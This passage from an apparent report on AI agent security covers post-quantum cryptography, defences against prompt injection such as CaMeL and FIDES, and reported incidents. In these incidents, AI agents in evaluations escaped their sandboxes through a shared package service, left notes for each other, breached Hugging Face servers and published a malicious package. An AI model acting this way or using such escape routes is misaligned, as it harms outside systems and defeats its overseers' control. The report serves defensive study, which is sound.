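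An eavesdropper could find a single unknown s by trying every value. With 768 unknowns, the best known attacks treat the equations as a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, and these attacks are far too slow to be practical.

A table of coefficients for 768 equations in 768 unknowns would contain 589,824 numbers. ML-KEM instead groups the unknowns into three polynomials of 256 numbers each, so that 2,304 numbers determine the whole table. Cryptographers call the resulting grid a structured lattice. The structure makes ML-KEM fast and compact, but it also gives an attacker a pattern to try to exploit.

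### Signing

ML-KEM does not show who is at the other end. An impostor could offer its own public key, so the machines also need signatures.

An ML-DSA key also consists of noisy equations. To sign a message, the signer picks a random mask y and hashes the message together with a rounded version of A·y. The hash determines a challenge c, and the signer publishes c and z = y + c·s. The verifier computes A·z − c·t, which equals A·y apart from a small error, then rounds it, hashes it with the message, and checks that the result gives c again. Some values of z would reveal something about s, so the signer discards those and starts again with a new mask.

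The other signature schemes need only a secure hash function, which turns any input into a short digest that nobody can feasibly reverse. To sign a single bit, the signer generates two secret random numbers and publishes the hash of each, then later reveals the first number to sign a 0 or the second to sign a 1. Each key can safely be used only once, because a second signature would expose more of its secrets. However, a tree of hashes can combine thousands of these one-time keys under one short public key.

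LMS and XMSS, two schemes that NIST approved in 2020, are "stateful", meaning that the signer must record which one-time keys it has used. If an administrator restores an old backup of that record, the signer may reuse a key, and an attacker may be able to forge a signature. SLH-DSA needs no record because it has so many keys that the signer can safely choose among them at random, but its signatures are larger and take longer to produce.

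### Sizes and hybrids

Sizes in bytes compare with those of today's elliptic curves as follows.

| Scheme | Purpose | Public key | Reply or signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| X25519 (elliptic curve) | Key exchange | 32 | 32 |
| ML-KEM-768 | Key exchange | 1,184 | 1,088 |
| Ed25519 (elliptic curve) | Signature | 32 | 64 |
| ML-DSA-65 | Signature | 1,952 | 3,309 |
| LMS, for 1,024 signatures | Signature | 56 | 1,452 |
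| SLH-DSA, smallest version | Signature | 32 | 7,856 |
| SLH-DSA, largest version | Signature | 64 | 49,856 |

Patton and Schwabe (2025), in *Prepping for post-quantum*, calculate that a post-quantum key exchange takes 2,272 bytes, compared with 64 for an elliptic-curve exchange. They also note that lattice schemes often need no more processor time than elliptic-curve schemes. The extra bytes hardly matter for a link between data centres or a software update of several gigabytes. They cause more trouble for small devices and for protocols whose designers expected everything to fit in one packet.

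Many owners run an old and a new algorithm together. Vought (2026), in *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, a memo from the White House budget office to US federal agencies, describes how this works in TLS 1.3, the protocol that secures web connections. The two machines carry out an X25519 exchange and an ML-KEM exchange, then combine the two secrets in one function to produce the session key, so an attacker has to break both exchanges. For a hybrid signature, the signer produces two signatures and the verifier must accept both. Vought calls the approach an "intricate and resource-intensive stopgap".

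A hybrid of X25519 and ML-KEM protects against an attack that breaks ML-KEM on an ordinary computer. X25519 gives no protection against a quantum computer, so security in that case depends entirely on ML-KEM. To guard against a quantum attack on lattices, an owner would have to combine ML-KEM with a post-quantum scheme based on different mathematics, such as HQC, which uses error-correcting codes and which NIST has selected for a later standard.

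### Where isolated AI systems depend on it

An air gap leaves an eavesdropper no outside traffic to record, but isolated systems still rely on public-key cryptography in several places.

Before staff install an update on an isolated machine, the machine checks the supplier's signature. If that signature uses RSA or an elliptic curve, an attacker with a quantum computer could calculate the supplier's private key from the public one and sign a malicious update, which the owner's staff would then carry across the air gap.

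Quantum-vulnerable signatures are harder to replace in hardware. Many chips will start only if the first software they load carries a valid signature, and the manufacturer fixes both the public key and the checking code permanently in the chip. The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026) quotes the NSA's warning that buying such devices without quantum-resistant protection could "require costly hardware replacement". If a chip bought today stays in service for 12 years and a quantum computer able to break its signature arrives in 10, anyone with that computer can sign the chip's firmware for the last 2 years. Hash-based signatures suit firmware because manufacturers sign it rarely, can keep a careful record of used keys, and cannot change the algorithm later.

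Attestation, the hardware's signed proof of which program is running, has the same weakness. An attacker who can forge the signature can get the decryption key for a model's weights released to their own machine. Vought tells agencies to move device attestation to post-quantum algorithms to prevent such impersonation.

Links between sites are the most exposed to recording because their cables may run for hundreds of kilometres. The SL5 draft puts two encryption devices from different manufacturers on each link. However, if both devices use elliptic curves for key agreement, the same quantum computer can break both despite their different manufacturers.

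The encryption controls in the draft by Thiergart and colleagues name no post-quantum algorithm. They require link encryptors with at least Level 3 validation under FIPS 140-3, a US standard for cryptographic modules. The level describes how well a module resists tampering and protects its keys, and a device that uses only elliptic curves can reach it. The controls leave other uses of cryptography to existing frameworks and the developer's own policies. The draft also calls for AI chips to carry identity keys fixed during manufacture. It describes the identity as "unforgeable", but this is true only while the signature scheme remains unbroken. The gap is surprising because the draft is about measures that take years to prepare, and building an algorithm into a chip is one of them. A developer that follows the draft should specify post-quantum algorithms when ordering chips and encryptors.

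### The deadlines

The White House's executive order *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks*, signed on 22 June 2026, covers US federal agencies' most valuable and sensitive systems outside national security. These systems must use post-quantum algorithms for key establishment by the end of 2030 and for digital signatures by the end of 2031. Vought's memo sets a 2035 deadline for the remaining systems. The order also calls for a rule that would require many federal contractors to comply by the end of 2030.

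National security systems have earlier deadlines. ExecutiveGov's *NSA to Develop PQC Resources for National Security Systems* reports that new commercial products for these systems must support quantum-resistant algorithms from 2027, and that by 2030 agencies will phase out equipment that can't support them.

The UK's NCSC recommends that organizations finish initial planning by 2028, migrate high-priority systems by 2031 and complete the transition by 2035, according to Biometric Update's *Anthropic’s findings leave digital identity’s post-quantum transition on track*. The EU's roadmap of June 2025 asks member states to begin the transition by the end of 2026, then protect high-risk uses by the end of 2030 and as many others as feasible by 2035.

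Upgrading key exchange before signatures makes sense for ordinary systems, because only encrypted traffic is at risk of being recorded now and decrypted later. The order should be reversed for permanent hardware keys, and the NSA tells its own sector to prioritise firmware signatures and hardware roots of trust. None of these dates binds a private AI developer that doesn't sell to governments. The web's move to post-quantum key exchange is nevertheless well advanced. Coin Insider's *NSA Urges Faster Post-Quantum Shift Amid AI Advances* quotes Cloudflare's figure that post-quantum encryption now protects 73 per cent of the human traffic reaching its network.

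### AI models as codebreakers

Post-quantum schemes are young, and several have failed. An attack that took an hour on a laptop broke SIKE, a candidate in NIST's competition. Since July 2026, AI models have been finding such weaknesses too.

HAWK, a candidate for a further signature standard, had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview found a better attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. The attack uses a symmetry in HAWK's lattice that nobody had exploited. For the smallest version, it reduced the expected work from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The attack remained impractical against larger versions, but restoring their intended strength would have required doubling the key size. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according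 to ITWeb's *The lock that will always be broken* (2026).

The same model sped up the best attack on a weakened version of AES, which has 7 rounds instead of 10, by a factor of 200 to 800. The attack is still useless in practice because the victim would have to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ messages chosen by the attacker. The model found its result in a week, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to confirm it.

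On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on lattices, written with an unreleased model. One gives a quantum algorithm for some of the problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA that is faster than earlier methods when the keys are enormous, but far slower than known attacks at the key sizes people use. The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) reports that Anthropic still rates both schemes among the strongest available, but that the result lowers its long-term confidence in structured lattices. The other three papers raised its confidence in unstructured lattices.

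The best outside check comes from the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of 21 independent cryptographers that saw the work in advance. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* reports that the group found the attack falls far short of breaking either standard. The group called the required computation "galactic", according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption*, but it expects somebody to improve the attack soon. If designers enlarged the schemes to compensate, the schemes' security against quantum computers would grow much more slowly than cryptographers had believed.

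Some cryptographers had doubts about the structure before this. In June, Daniel J. Bernstein pointed out on the cr.yp.to blog (2026) that a quantum computer could efficiently break a well-known 2009 encryption system that used the same kind of polynomials as ML-KEM. That attack does not carry over to ML-KEM, which combines several polynomials where the older system used one. In October, *Beyond LWE* (2026) examined what would follow if somebody solved the dihedral coset problem, a quantum problem with known connections to lattices. Its audit found that the published argument for structured lattices does not establish a break of ML-KEM with the parameters ML-KEM uses.

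Nobody has publicly shown an AI-assisted attack that weakens a standardized post-quantum scheme at the sizes in use. Pausing migration would make things worse because owners would stay on RSA and elliptic curves, which need far fewer quantum resources to break. The review group recommends that owners continue migrating, choose the highest security level each application can support, combine schemes based on different mathematics, and build systems that let them replace an algorithm quickly.

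The NSA's advisory of 2 December cites discoveries by AI companies as a reason for urgency, but the government has not confirmed whether this refers only to Anthropic's published papers. In a joint statement the same day, the NSA and two other US agencies found no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA recommends isolating and monitoring systems that owners cannot upgrade at once. An air gap can thus give owners more time to replace weak cryptography, but it can't protect data that an attacker recorded before they disconnected the system.

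### The agent that holds the key

Encryption is meant to ensure that nobody without the key can read the data, provided that the underlying problem is hard to solve, the code is correct and the key stays secret. This protection doesn't depend on whether the person or agent without the key is honest.

No one has proved the first assumption. A proof that any public-key scheme is secure would also settle P versus NP, the open question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Cryptographers trust ML-KEM because many capable people have tried to break it and failed. The HAWK attack weakens that evidence somewhat, since two years of expert review missed a flaw that a model found in days. An encrypted file within an isolated agent's reach might also become less secure as the agent gets better at mathematics, whereas a physical air gap does not.

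Faulty code is a more common problem than flawed algorithms. Mythos Preview had already found vulnerabilities in several major cryptographic libraries, and those came from programmers' mistakes, not the algorithms. In 2023, headlines claimed that AI had broken Kyber, the scheme that became ML-KEM. Cloudflare's *No, AI did not break post-quantum cryptography* (2023) explains that the research attacked a particular implementation. Such attacks work out the key from physical signs of a computation, such as the time it takes, so a stronger algorithm does not prevent them.

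Encryption also does not protect data from an agent that needs to read it. An agent that summarizes confidential records must either be able to use the decryption key or have another program decrypt the records for it. If it then follows a planted instruction and sends the records to an attacker's server over a connection secured with ML-KEM, the encryption will stop others from reading them in transit, but the attacker will still be able to read them.

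Keeping the key in a separate hardware module stops the agent from copying it, so the agent can no longer use the key once the owner cuts off its access to the module. Until then, a module that signs or decrypts whatever the agent submits is as useful to the agent as the key itself. The owner can deny the agent any access to the module, or have something outside the agent's control decide which requests the module accepts.

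## Limiting agents that must stay connected

An agent that answers email or pays bills can't do its job behind an air gap. Its owner has to leave some outside connections open and limit what the agent can do with them. These limits are harder to design than an air gap because they must hold even if the model misbehaves, yet still let legitimate messages and payments through.

### Three conditions for a leak

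An attacker can steal data through an agent that can read private data, reads content the attacker can influence, and can send information out (Willison, 2025, *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*). Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", advises users to avoid combining all three.

Removing any one of these conditions would have stopped the theft of API keys from Claude Code. The developer could have cut the outbound connection, kept the key file off the machine, or let the agent read only files the developer had written, which would have excluded the planted sentence. The last remedy is the weakest, because an agent that reads only trusted files can still leak data by mistake or for some purpose of its own.

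The owner of an email agent can realistically remove only its outbound channel, because a mailbox contains private messages and anyone can write to it. Willison reports that vendors usually fix such leaks by closing that channel, but it is hard to close completely because web requests, images and links for the user to click can all carry data. A single tool may also combine private data, untrusted input and an outbound channel. Willison's example is a connector for GitHub, a site where programmers share code, that could read problem reports filed by anyone, read private projects, and publish changes that exposed those projects' contents.

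An owner who fears fraud needs controls on the agent's actions as well as on data leaks, because an agent can pay a forged invoice without leaking anything.

### Paying an invoice through CaMeL

Suppose a user tells an agent to read and pay an invoice that arrived by email. The invoice contains a hidden instruction to forward the company's other invoices to an outside address. In an ordinary agent, the model that reads the invoice also chooses the next action, so the hidden instruction can influence that choice.

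CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, divides the work between two models and an ordinary program. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe the design, which would handle the invoice like this:

1. The planning model sees the user's request and descriptions of the tools, but not the invoice. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python that opens the invoice, extracts the account number and the amount, and sends the payment.
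2. An interpreter runs this program. It opens the invoice and labels the text as untrusted.
3. A second model reads the text and returns the account number and the amount in a fixed format. It has no tools, so the hidden sentence cannot make it send anything.
4. The interpreter stores the two values with labels that record where they came from and who may read them. It does not show them to the planning model.
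5. Before making the payment, the interpreter gives the values and their labels to a policy, a short function that allows or refuses the action.

The hidden sentence fails because no line of the program forwards email. But the attacker could also have put their own account number on the invoice. The second model would then copy that number correctly, and the program would pay the attacker unless the policy blocked the payment.

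Nikolaou and colleagues give a rule that no payment may use a recipient or an amount from untrusted data. This rule would block fraudulent invoices, but it would also block every honest one, because the account number and the amount always come from the invoice. A workable policy could take the account number from the company's own supplier records and accept the amount only if it matches an open purchase order. An attacker could then at most get a real supplier paid for a real order, perhaps too early.

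Labels have no effect unless a policy checks them. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) gives an example in which an agent takes a recipient's address from an untrusted email. The address keeps its untrusted label, but the policy checks only the subject and body of the new message, so the agent can send the message to that address.

### How well CaMeL works

AgentDojo is a set of 97 simulated tasks in office work, banking, travel and the chat program Slack, with attacks planted in the material the agent reads. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, adapted it for teams of agents, in which one agent receives the user's request and delegates parts to specialists. They ran 949 attack cases on each of five models. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded.

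| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL on each agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% |

CaMeL made a large difference for the models that were easy to fool. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL, so the test reveals little about CaMeL's value for that model. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that stronger, adaptive attacks might still succeed against GPT-5.5. They ran CaMeL without any policies on data, so their results show that attackers could rarely add actions to a plan, but not whether CaMeL would catch a false account number. The test was not fully independent, because one of the researchers, Ilia Shumailov, helped design CaMeL.

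The protection reduces what agents can do. On a separate set of 112 industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Most failures occurred because the planning model had to write the whole program before seeing any data. For example, if an invoice refers to a credit note in another file, a program that doesn't open that file cannot account for the credit. CaMeL is also much slower than defences that only filter text or reword the prompt, according to *ToolFence* (2026), because it may have to rewrite a faulty program and call the second model several times.

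### When one agent instructs another

The few attacks that succeeded against CaMeL all exploited the handover between agents. In a demonstration by Peters-Gill and colleagues, a user asked the system to send Julie a summary of job applicants' details on Slack. One agent read the database, which contained a planted instruction to email the details to an outsider. The coordinating agent included the resulting summary in its request to a messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so its planning model read the planted instruction and added the email to its program.

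Each agent had followed CaMeL's rules, but the untrusted text became trusted when it passed from one agent to the next. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions about what users can ask for, this weakness exists in any such hierarchy of two or more agents with a source of untrusted data.

The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data separately. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and the receiving agent's planning model sees only the names of the data values. No attack succeeded against multi-CaMeL in the same test, but it lowered success on the maintenance tasks by a further 3.2 points on average.

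The interpreter can still mislabel a value. Suppose a program sets a payment's priority to "normal" and changes it to "urgent" if the invoice contains a request for urgent payment. If there is no such request, "normal" can keep its trusted label even though the invoice determined the outcome. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that multi-CaMeL inherits this flaw from CaMeL. The flaw matters because the interpreter is part of the trusted computing base.

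### FIDES and checks before execution

Microsoft's FIDES lets the planning model choose each step after seeing the result of the last one. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes how FIDES hides untrusted results behind variable names. The planner can pass hidden text to a tool without reading it. It can also query an isolated model about the text and allow only certain answers, such as yes or no. An attacker may be able to falsify the answer, but a single yes or no cannot contain a planted instruction.

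FIDES labels data by trustworthiness and by permitted readers. If Alice, Bob and Carol may read one document, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a text based on both. One policy permits important actions only if untrusted material has not influenced the choice of action. Another permits a message only if every recipient may read its contents.

In Microsoft's tests on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent. FIDES reduced this to 21 without its policy checks and to zero with them. The next table gives the percentage of ordinary tasks the agents completed when nobody was attacking.

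| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policy checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent with policy checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES with policy checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Adding policy checks to an ordinary agent lowers its average score across the four settings from 84 to 42 per cent. FIDES recovers part of the loss, reaching 50 per cent. Using a stronger model, OpenAI's o1, raised FIDES's score on travel tasks from 41 to 68 per cent. In many of the failed banking tasks, the policy refused the payment by design. The task told the agent to follow the instructions in an untrusted file, and the policy blocked the payment once the agent had read it. An instruction to make whatever payment an invoice specifies would fail in the same way.

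These security results depend on accurate labels. Costa and colleagues labelled a type of data as untrusted if at least one attack in AgentDojo used it, but an owner deploying an agent has no list of future attacks.

CaMeLoT adds a check before CaMeL runs the plan. It converts the plan into a diagram of every order in which the steps could happen, then uses a program called a model checker to search them all for rule violations. If a company requires a manager's approval before any payment, the checker can reject a plan that lacks an approval step before the agent opens any files. It also shows the planning model a sequence of steps that breaks the rule, so the model can repair the plan. The checker sometimes rejects a safe plan because the diagram allows a loop to repeat any number of times.

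### Enforcement below the agent

CaMeL and FIDES check calls to a known set of tools. A programming agent that can run any command also needs checks at a lower level. To open a file or use the network, any command it runs must make a request to the operating system, known as a system call.

*ClawLess* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, April 2026) describes a system that enforces rules on an agent's system calls. Lu, Wang and colleagues assume that an agent can mount sophisticated attacks on any security mechanism and that somebody will eventually lure it into doing so. One rule lets an agent use the web freely until it reads a sensitive file, after which it may never again write to an outbound connection. If the model runs on a provider's computers, the agent would then lose contact with its own model. If the owner exempts that connection, the file's contents can go to the provider.

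Translating such a rule into system calls takes care because Linux has several calls that do almost the same thing. One of them, sendfile, copies a file straight to a network connection, so ClawLess has to treat it as both reading and writing. If a designer overlooks one such call, the agent has a way out, as Claude Code had with ping. Lu and colleagues report no tests of ClawLess, so it is unknown how well it works or how it affects an agent's speed.

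The agent also needs a sandbox that it can't easily escape. An ordinary container, such as one made with Docker, shares the host's operating-system kernel, so a flaw in that kernel may let the agent out. ClawLess uses gVisor, a program that handles most system calls itself and passes few to the host. A small virtual machine gives the agent its own kernel and relies on the processor to keep it separate from the host. Lu and colleagues rate gVisor and virtual machines as equally secure but note that an agent in a virtual machine has more difficulty working with the host's files.

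Owners can also keep passwords and keys outside the sandbox. For example, when the agent sends a payment request, a separate program adds the bank password after the request leaves the sandbox. The agent can use the password but cannot copy it, as with a key held in a hardware module.

Network rules are safest on separate hardware that the agent cannot reconfigure even if it takes over the host, such as a standalone firewall or a network card with its own processor. Such a device could limit the agent to the bank's address, but it could not distinguish a correct payment from a fraudulent one because both would travel over the same encrypted connection.

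Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) tested some of these measures independently in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*. They ran 16 attacks on OpenClaw, a popular general-purpose agent, and on three similar systems, mostly with the recommended settings. All 16 succeeded against OpenClaw. NVIDIA's NemoClaw, which runs OpenClaw inside a sandbox with a network filter and keeps credentials out of its reach, stopped only five. It protected the credentials, the settings and the agent's core files, and it blocked visits to arbitrary websites. But attackers could still make the agent message strangers, as they could with all four systems.

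### Turning a request into a policy

All these designs need somebody to write the right policy. An Android developer can list an app's permissions in advance because the app has a fixed purpose, but an agent gets a new task with every request, usually in loose language. A user who writes "Pay this invoice" has not specified which account is correct, how much is too much, or what to do if the goods never arrived.

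*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists translating requests into enforceable rules as an open research problem. A rule such as "do not share sensitive data" cannot be enforced until somebody defines "sensitive", and the definition changes with the situation. A language model could write a policy for each request, but the owner would again depend on a model's judgement. The paper calls for software that translates requests into formal rules and verifies the result, but notes that any automatic check of whether the rules match the request will itself be uncertain, because ordinary language is ambiguous.

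Nikolaou and colleagues use a model to propose rules from the user's request, then a conventional program to reject any that are malformed or refer to nonexistent tools. This program cannot detect a well-formed rule that misstates what the user wanted. For now, exact policies are most practical for narrow, repeated jobs such as paying known suppliers, where the owner can write the rules once and test them.

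### Labels that spread

When a model reads several sources, any of them may have influenced its answer, so a careful system applies all their restrictions to the answer. After a few steps, nearly all of the agent's output may count as both secret and untrusted, and the policy then blocks almost everything. This is why the ordinary agent with policy checks completed only a fifth of the Slack tasks.

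The system could remove a source, run the model again and drop that source's label if the answer doesn't change. This would let more tasks through, but if the test misses a source's influence, it could also let through an attack that strict labels would have stopped.

Owners can also authorize exceptions. The purchase-order check, for example, allows an untrusted amount to be used for one purpose after it has been compared with a trusted record. A supplier's digital signature could support another exception, although a genuine supplier can still send a wrong invoice.

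### Users who approve everything

Many products ask the user to decide doubtful cases. Pirch and colleagues note that users tend to grant more access than necessary, and Costa and colleagues warn of confirmation fatigue. Someone who has approved fifty legitimate payments may well approve the next one without reading it.

In 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default in Claude Code for several paid plans, which Willison takes as a sign of the company's confidence in it. In this mode a model assesses the agent's actions, alongside fixed permission rules and an optional sandbox. Fatigue doesn't affect the model, and users may pay more attention if they see fewer prompts. But Anthropic is judging its own product, and a language model is too complex to serve as a reference monitor.

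### Wrong values in a permitted action

Even a perfect policy on who may receive a message does not guarantee that the message is correct. Costa and colleagues describe an email that tells the isolated model to write an empty summary. FIDES would then send that summary to the right person without breaking any rule.

This can also happen without an attacker. In some of the maintenance tasks that Peters-Gill and colleagues ran, a specialist agent could not find data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby dates instead. The coordinating agent had fixed its program in advance and carried on with the wrong data.

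A company can check an invoice against its purchase order, an independent record of what the amount should be. It has no such record for checking a summary of a week's email, so the summary's accuracy depends on the model unless somebody also reads the emails.

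## What still has to be trusted

An owner who removes or guards an agent's routes to harm, as the third premise requires, relies on the boundary instead of the agent's conduct. The boundary includes the equipment, its settings, the staff who maintain it and the companies that supplied it. Relying on the boundary is an improvement only if people can check it better than they can check a model. In 2026, agents got past several boundaries that their developers had believed were sound.

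### The parts of a boundary

| Trusted part | How it can fail | How people can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware and its suppliers | Someone alters or counterfeits a component before delivery | Test and inspect samples, trace parts to their makers, buy from several suppliers |
| Firmware, the software built into devices | It contains a flaw, or an attacker replaces it | Verify its signature at start-up and compare its digest with the maker's |
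| Isolation software, such as the sandbox, the kernel and shared services | A flaw lets the agent exceed its limits | Hire people to attack it, and prove small parts correct |
| Policy and settings | They permit more than the owner intended | Try forbidden actions from inside before each run |
| Administrators | They make a mistake, take a bribe or dismiss an alarm | Require two people for sensitive changes, and keep logs that administrators cannot edit |
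| The building | An intruder opens a server or attaches a cable | Guard it, inspect it, and seal equipment so that tampering shows |

Settings are the easiest of these to check, because a program inside the sandbox can test in seconds whether it can reach an outside address. Hardware is the hardest to check. Stripping a chip layer by layer to examine its circuits destroys it, so inspectors can examine only a sample, not the chip in use. Buyers therefore have to rely partly on the supplier, and the SL5 draft includes screening of the supplier's developers as well as tests for counterfeits and tampering.

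A single guarantee can also depend on several parts. Thiergart and colleagues note that NVIDIA's Blackwell AI chips rely on a protected area in the server's main processor to isolate their memory. The owner has to trust both chips, which sometimes come from different manufacturers. Firmware can undermine a correct kernel because it starts before the kernel and controls the devices the kernel uses.

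Even moderate security requires getting many things right. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) lists 262 controls for protecting model weights against organized crime and insiders. RAND's researchers think a developer could put them in place within six to twelve months, but someone then has to keep them all working as staff and equipment change.

### OpenAI's package service

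The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were part of a test of how well OpenAI's models could attack software. OpenAI assumed that agents in separate sandboxes could not reach the outside world or each other. But the agents shared a package service, Artifactory, which had internet access to download packages, as OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains.

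The agents exploited previously unknown flaws in the service to send their own requests, then used credentials that other people had left exposed online. According to OpenAI's August technical report, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

The report shows how many chances OpenAI's staff had to stop this:

- On 12 May an agent left a note in the package service asking other agents for a missing file. This needed no flaw, because OpenAI had given the agents a shared credential that allowed them to write files there.
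- In late May agents reached the internet through the service. An internal team noticed both the messages and some of the forbidden internet access.
- On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. The staff on call traced the activity to the evaluation and advised that there was no need to stop it.
- On 4 July the agents' heavy use crashed the service. Responders found that someone had gained administrator-level control of it, took it offline, revoked the credentials and blocked the flaw they knew about.
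- On 7 July the evaluations resumed. A day later agents were back on the internet by way of a different flaw.
- On 19 July another alarm led to the investigation that connected the agents to the attack on Hugging Face.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a failure to act on several warnings. The boundary could fail even if all the staff were honest. The leaders who handled the July outage did not realize that agents were using the service to communicate, although colleagues had seen this in May and June. Requiring two people to approve sensitive changes would not have helped, because the mistake was letting a run continue.

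OpenAI now requires high-risk code to run inside virtual machines, behind two independent sets of network controls, one at the sandbox and one in the surrounding cluster. Technical controls block this code from reaching the internet, even through another service, except for a cached-access service for specific tasks. OpenAI is also replacing or restricting the remaining shared services. It now expects staff who receive a serious alarm to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

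Outsiders have checked only part of this account. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked two research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the incident, but only the events of 7 to 13 July. The public mostly has to trust OpenAI about the warnings in May and June and the quality of the repairs.

### The tests run with Irregular

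Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, tests the hacking abilities of AI models for their developers. The SC Media commentary *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* describes a test of an OpenAI model in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. According to its instructions, the model had no internet access, but it did. A fictional target's name happened to match a real domain, and the model broke into the real site as though it were part of the exercise.

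On 30 July Anthropic disclosed similar failures. It had reviewed more than 141,000 runs of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which its models, working in third-party test environments, reached real systems. In one, a model solved an exercise by publishing a malicious package in a public registry, and real machines downloaded and ran it. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports 15 affected systems. For the owners of those machines, this was a supply chain attack, the first kind of failure that a software buyer has to worry about. Two of the affected organizations that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed anything.

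Three cases in 141,000 runs is about one in 47,000. This rate is weak evidence of how often a model will use an open route, because most of the runs may have had none.

According to SC Media, Irregular traced its customers' public disclosures to the same problem in one test scenario, fixed the problem and notified the affected parties. It has also described further work on documenting its setups, sharing forensic evidence and rechecking its environments. The commentary argues that customers should have a contractual right to learn later whether their tests used a faulty configuration. This proposal is sensible because a developer that hires a testing company also relies on that company's administrators and usually cannot inspect their settings.

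### Software flaws and wrong settings

A program can fail because a flaw makes it behave in ways its makers didn't intend, or because it correctly follows a wrong setting. OpenAI's package service had unreported flaws. Irregular's environment was set up with an open connection that should have been closed.

A test from inside the sandbox would probably have exposed Irregular's open connection before the run began. It would have found nothing wrong at OpenAI, because its sandboxes could not contact the internet directly. Finding the indirect route through the package service in advance required someone to ask what the service could reach and whether an agent could make it send other requests.

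OpenAI's boundary also had a weakness in its design, rather than in its code or settings. The designers let agents that were supposed to be isolated write to a shared service so that packages would install. If the service had held a fixed set of packages and had no internet connection, the flaws would not have given the agents a way out through it, but the agents could still have left each other notes.

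None of these environments was air-gapped. The agents reached outside systems over network connections, so the incidents are evidence about isolation enforced by software and settings. They do not show whether a capable agent could get data out of a machine with no network connection.

Boundaries also weaken over time. OpenAI warns that several unrelated changes, made over days or weeks, can combine to open a gap, and that a group of agents may find it quickly. The company therefore plans to have its own models attack its research environments regularly.

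### What the seL4 proof covers

Formal verification can provide stronger assurance than testing for some software. It produces a mathematical proof, checked by a computer, that a program meets a written specification. The proof covers every possible input, not only those that somebody tested. The National Academies' *Defense Software for a Contested Future* (2025) calls formal methods the gold standard for high-assurance software.

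The best-known example is seL4, a small operating-system kernel whose verification Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues described in *seL4* (2009). The kernel controls which programs may use which areas of memory and which may send each other messages, so it can serve as the core of a reference monitor. It had 8,700 lines of the programming language C and about 600 lines of assembly code, which is written directly in the processor's instructions.

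The researchers first wrote an abstract specification of what each request to the kernel should do, then a more detailed version, and finally the C code. At each step they proved that the new version can do only what the previous one allows. For example, if the specification lets a program read a piece of memory only when it holds a permission for it, no sequence of requests can make the C code grant access without that permission. The proof also rules out crashes and writes outside the kernel's own memory, two common sources of break-ins. While working on the proof, the researchers found more than 100 bugs that testing had missed.

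Writing the kernel took about two person-years, but the proof took 11, and developing the tools took another nine. The proof ran to about 200,000 lines, or 23 for every line of C. At 11 person-years for 8,700 lines, a proof of the Linux kernel, which has more than 30 million lines, would take some 38,000 person-years. This estimate is probably too low, because larger programs have more parts that can affect each other.

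The original proof left several things as assumptions:

- The compiler, which translates C into processor instructions, works correctly. Researchers later removed this assumption for some processors by proving that the compiled program matches the C code.
- The assembly code and about 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct.
- The processor behaves as its manual describes, and no attached device writes to memory behind the kernel's back.

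Later work proved that seL4 can stop one program from altering or reading another's data if permissions are set suitably. The proof does not cover timing, so Lampson's covert channels remain possible. The hardware assumption can also fail. In 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in common processors that let a program infer other programs' data from small timing differences.

Formal methods can prove the absence of exploitable vulnerabilities, as the US Senate's Armed Services Committee has written, but only of those that the specification rules out, and only on hardware that meets the proof's assumptions. A verified kernel such as seL4 also enforces whatever permissions it is given, so if an administrator gives the sandbox a network connection by mistake, as in the tests with Irregular, the kernel will let the agent use it.

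### Attacking a verified helicopter

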